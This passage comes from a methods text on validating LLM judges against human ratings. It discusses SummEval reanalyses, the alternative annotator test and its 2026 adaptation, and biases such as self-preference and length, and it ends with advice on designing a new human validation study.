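A paper might report that the judge correlates with the human average at 0.27, while pairs of annotators correlate at only 0.22. The judge would then seem to match the annotators better than they match each other, although it does worse than the annotators in both rows of the table.

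The choice of target makes a similar difference with real ratings. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed coherence scores from G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4 to rate summaries. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the median of *SummEval*'s three experts and 0.43 with a single expert. The choice can also change which judge ranks first. On summaries whose relevance all three experts had scored differently, Mistral Large 2 was the best match for the median and Claude 3 Sonnet for a single expert.

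### Grouping summaries by human agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's results separately for texts on which people agree and texts on which they don't. They did this for *SummEval*, using ordinal alpha. The table shows their results for coherence, leaving out the summaries on which exactly two experts gave the same score:

| Experts' scores | Share of summaries | Alpha among experts | Alpha, G-Eval and expert median | Alpha, Mistral and expert median |
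|---|---|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 100% | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| All three the same | 12% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| All three different | 21% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Mistral seems nearly as good as the experts across all summaries, but far better than them where they disagree and far worse where they are unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels largely create the illusion that automatic judges behave like the human majority. The same illusion can make a random judge look good. If two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, a coin toss always matches one of them, so its agreement with the annotators is higher than their agreement with each other.

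The warning is useful, but the human figures in the lower rows exaggerate the contrast. Alpha among the experts is 1.00 in the unanimous group because the researchers selected summaries that the experts had scored identically. Comparing the judge with a fourth expert would have been fairer, because that expert would not have matched those scores every time either.

In the unanimous group, G-Eval's alpha was lower than over all summaries, but its rank correlation with the experts' median rose from 0.53 to 0.61. It apparently ranked these summaries more as the experts did, but still used the scale differently. Mistral never gave a 1 for coherence and almost never a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of summaries. People also agree most at the two ends of the scale, so a judge that rarely uses the ends will look worst where people are unanimous.

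For criteria on which people reasonably differ, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of ratings. They group summaries by the experts' median score, then use the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* to measure how far the judge's ratings differ from the experts' within each group. The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They then average the results across groups, weighting each group by its size.

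Suppose 20% of the experts' ratings for summaries with a median of 4 are 3s, 60% are 4s and 20% are 5s. A judge that gives all these summaries a 4 gets a divergence of 0.24. A judge that assigns 3s, 4s and 5s at random in the same proportions gets 0, although it can't distinguish between summaries in the group. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can miss errors on individual texts, and they recommend it as a supplement to correlations. The measure is better suited to studying how readers' opinions vary than to finding the best estimate of each summary's quality.

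### The alternative annotator test

A correlation doesn't settle whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, because there is no agreed cut-off. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or no answer. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, check whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators' scores. A tie counts for both.
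2. Calculate how often the judge was at least as close as the annotator, and how often the annotator was at least as close as the judge.
3. Subtract a margin from the annotator's rate, because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the reduced rate. If it is, the judge beats that annotator.
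5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

If annotators A, B and C give a summary 5, 4 and 2, and the judge gives it 4, the judge is closer than C to the scores of A and B, and closer than A to the scores of B and C. It ties with B, who gave the same score. The judge does well because its score is near the middle. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, the best possible judge under this test predicts the annotators' average, so a judge can beat every individual annotator without adding any information beyond what the group provides.

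The margin makes the test lenient. Suppose an expert is strictly closer on 45% of summaries, the judge is strictly closer on 35%, and they tie on 20%. Counting ties for both, the expert's rate is 0.65 and the judge's is 0.55. With 100 summaries the judge wouldn't beat this expert, but with 400 it would, because 0.55 would then be significantly higher than 0.45, the expert's rate minus the margin of 0.20. A judge with the same record against all three experts would pass, even though each expert was closer more often than the judge. Accepting slightly worse scores for a much lower price is reasonable when labelling a large dataset, but harder to justify when comparing two summarisers that differ by a tenth of a point.

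### Passing and failing on *SummEval*

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on *SummEval*. None passed on all four criteria together when the prompt contained only instructions. When the researchers tested each criterion separately, five models passed for coherence, three for relevance, one for consistency and none for fluency. The experts had revised some outlying scores after seeing each other's, so the models may have been compared with people who agreed more than independent annotators would.

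Only Mistral 7B, a small model, passed the test for consistency, even though its scores had a correlation of just 0.10 with the experts'. GPT-4o failed despite a correlation of 0.62. The experts had given 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral 7B gave a 5 to 97%, so its scores were usually close to theirs without distinguishing good summaries from bad. The test doesn't correct for chance, so it has the same weakness as agreement coefficients that are high when annotators give 5s out of habit. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rare scores in such cases.

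They also found that adding rated examples to the prompt helps. With instructions alone, GPT-4o-mini gave 31% of summaries a 5 for consistency, and with four examples it gave 84% a 5. With such examples, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on the four criteria together, on average over repeated small samples. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from the models using the scale differently from the human raters, which matters little if researchers only want to rank systems.

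Those models are now old, but newer ones don't all do well on the same summaries. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to studies in which different people rate different items. It replaces one of three human ratings of each item with the judge's and recalculates alpha, which corrects for chance. The judge passes if the new alpha is significantly higher than the original minus a margin of 10% of the gap between the original and 1.

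The experts' alpha on a sample from *SummEval* was 0.60. It rose to 0.65 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one expert, and fell to 0.54 with GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.28 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The margin was 10% of 0.40, or 0.04, so a judge failed if it brought alpha below 0.56. With the standard prompt, eight of the 11 judges fell below that threshold.

Low human agreement undermines this test too. Omar and colleagues simulated judges that assigned labels at random. These judges never passed when alpha among the simulated people was above 0.1, but they passed in 6% to 12% of runs when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05. Zhang and colleagues' freelancers would fall in the middle range, since their alpha was 0.07 when they chose which news summary they preferred. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2.

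### Consistent scores and correct scores

LLM judges usually give consistent scores when rerun. Granqvist and colleagues ran each of their candidate judges three times on 30 answers from a chemistry assistant. Fleiss kappa between the runs was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5, compared with 0.54 among the five human experts. The experts' agreement with their own earlier scores is a fairer comparison, but it was also lower, at a weighted kappa of 0.69.

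Consistency is a real advantage, because a judge with little random error needs fewer repeated scores. But it isn't evidence of validity. In Elangovan and colleagues' coherence data, Claude 3 Sonnet was the most consistent of the three judges and matched the experts worst:

| Judge | Alpha between its own repeated scores | Alpha with the expert median |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.24 |
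| Mistral Large 2 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| G-Eval | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Researchers can make many judges almost perfectly consistent by turning off the randomness in the model's output, but the scores can still be wrong. Running one judge 60 times is like asking the same annotator 60 times. Suppose the judge favours system B by 0.1 points for a reason unrelated to quality, and the difference between the two systems' scores on an article has a standard deviation of 1. This bias equals one standard error with 100 articles but ten with 10,000, at which point an ordinary significance test will show a highly significant gain.

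Granqvist and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, note that LLM judges can favour outputs from their own model, longer answers, certain formats, and answers in a particular position when comparing two. These biases may have changed in size since 2023, so researchers need to measure them in the judge they plan to use. *SummEval* is of little use for measuring a judge's preference for its own model, because its summaries date from 2020 or earlier and none came from a current model. A judge could agree with the experts on all of them and still favour its own model family in a new comparison.

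Length is a harder problem because annotators may share the judge's bias towards long summaries. If coherence and an unrelated preference for length each account for half of what annotators share, as in an earlier example, a judge that measured only length and a judge that measured only coherence would both correlate with the average of three annotators at 0.48. Comparing them with human ratings could not show which was right. The attenuation formula doesn't help either, since it counts everything that annotators share as the truth.

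### Whether judges can replace annotators

Calderon et al. and Omar et al. both conclude that automatic judges can replace people for some tasks, but that researchers need to test this each time. In the 2026 study, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. In many of the passing cases, adding the judge also raised agreement, which suggests the judge was closer to the consensus than another person from the same pool would have been.

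Omar and colleagues could check their verdicts against correct answers for one set of images. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, and here their average accuracy was 94%. Coherence has no correct answers to check against, and a judge that shared the annotators' mistakes would be more likely to pass.

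Elangovan and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that agreement statistics were designed for people, who make random errors and are interchangeable, while a model's errors are systematic and hard to predict. Omar and colleagues partly agree, stating that their test can't detect errors that judges share with people. Passing can also hide differences between groups of readers. On a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, four judges passed when the researchers pooled all the ratings, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

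Replacing human raters with an automatic judge is therefore easiest to justify when the raters agree well, the judge has passed checks on similar texts, and the systems differ clearly. A judge can reasonably screen 20 versions of a summariser and discard the worst 15. Its scores are much weaker evidence that the best version beats a close rival, especially if the judge comes from the same model family as one of the two.

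### The human study that a judge still needs

Validating a judge requires new human ratings of the kind of summaries it will score. *SummEval* is public, and Calderon and colleagues warn that models may have seen it during training. The new sample should include summaries from current systems, both inside and outside the judge's own model family. At least three people should independently rate about 100 summaries. Researchers should then test the judge on each criterion separately and report human agreement beside its results. If they add rated examples to the judge's prompt, they should leave those summaries out of the test.

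Planted errors can test automatic judges as well as annotators. Other planted changes can reveal biases that ratings alone can't. Researchers can add a sentence that repeats part of the summary and check that the relevance score doesn't rise. When the judge compares two summaries, researchers can swap their order and count how often the judge's choice changes. The correct result of each check is known in advance, so these checks work even when annotators and the judge both favour long summaries.

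To rank systems, researchers also need to compare the gap between systems in the judge's scores with the gap in human ratings. If people rate system B 0.1 points above system A and the judge scores it 0.4 points above, the judge may be biased towards B even if its scores for individual summaries correlate well with human ratings. Detecting such a bias takes far more annotators than the three that the replacement tests require. In the previous section's examples, the human gap had a standard error of 0.104 with 60 annotators and 0.069 with 120. The smaller study would reliably detect only a bias well above 0.2 points, and even the larger one could not reliably detect a bias of 0.1.
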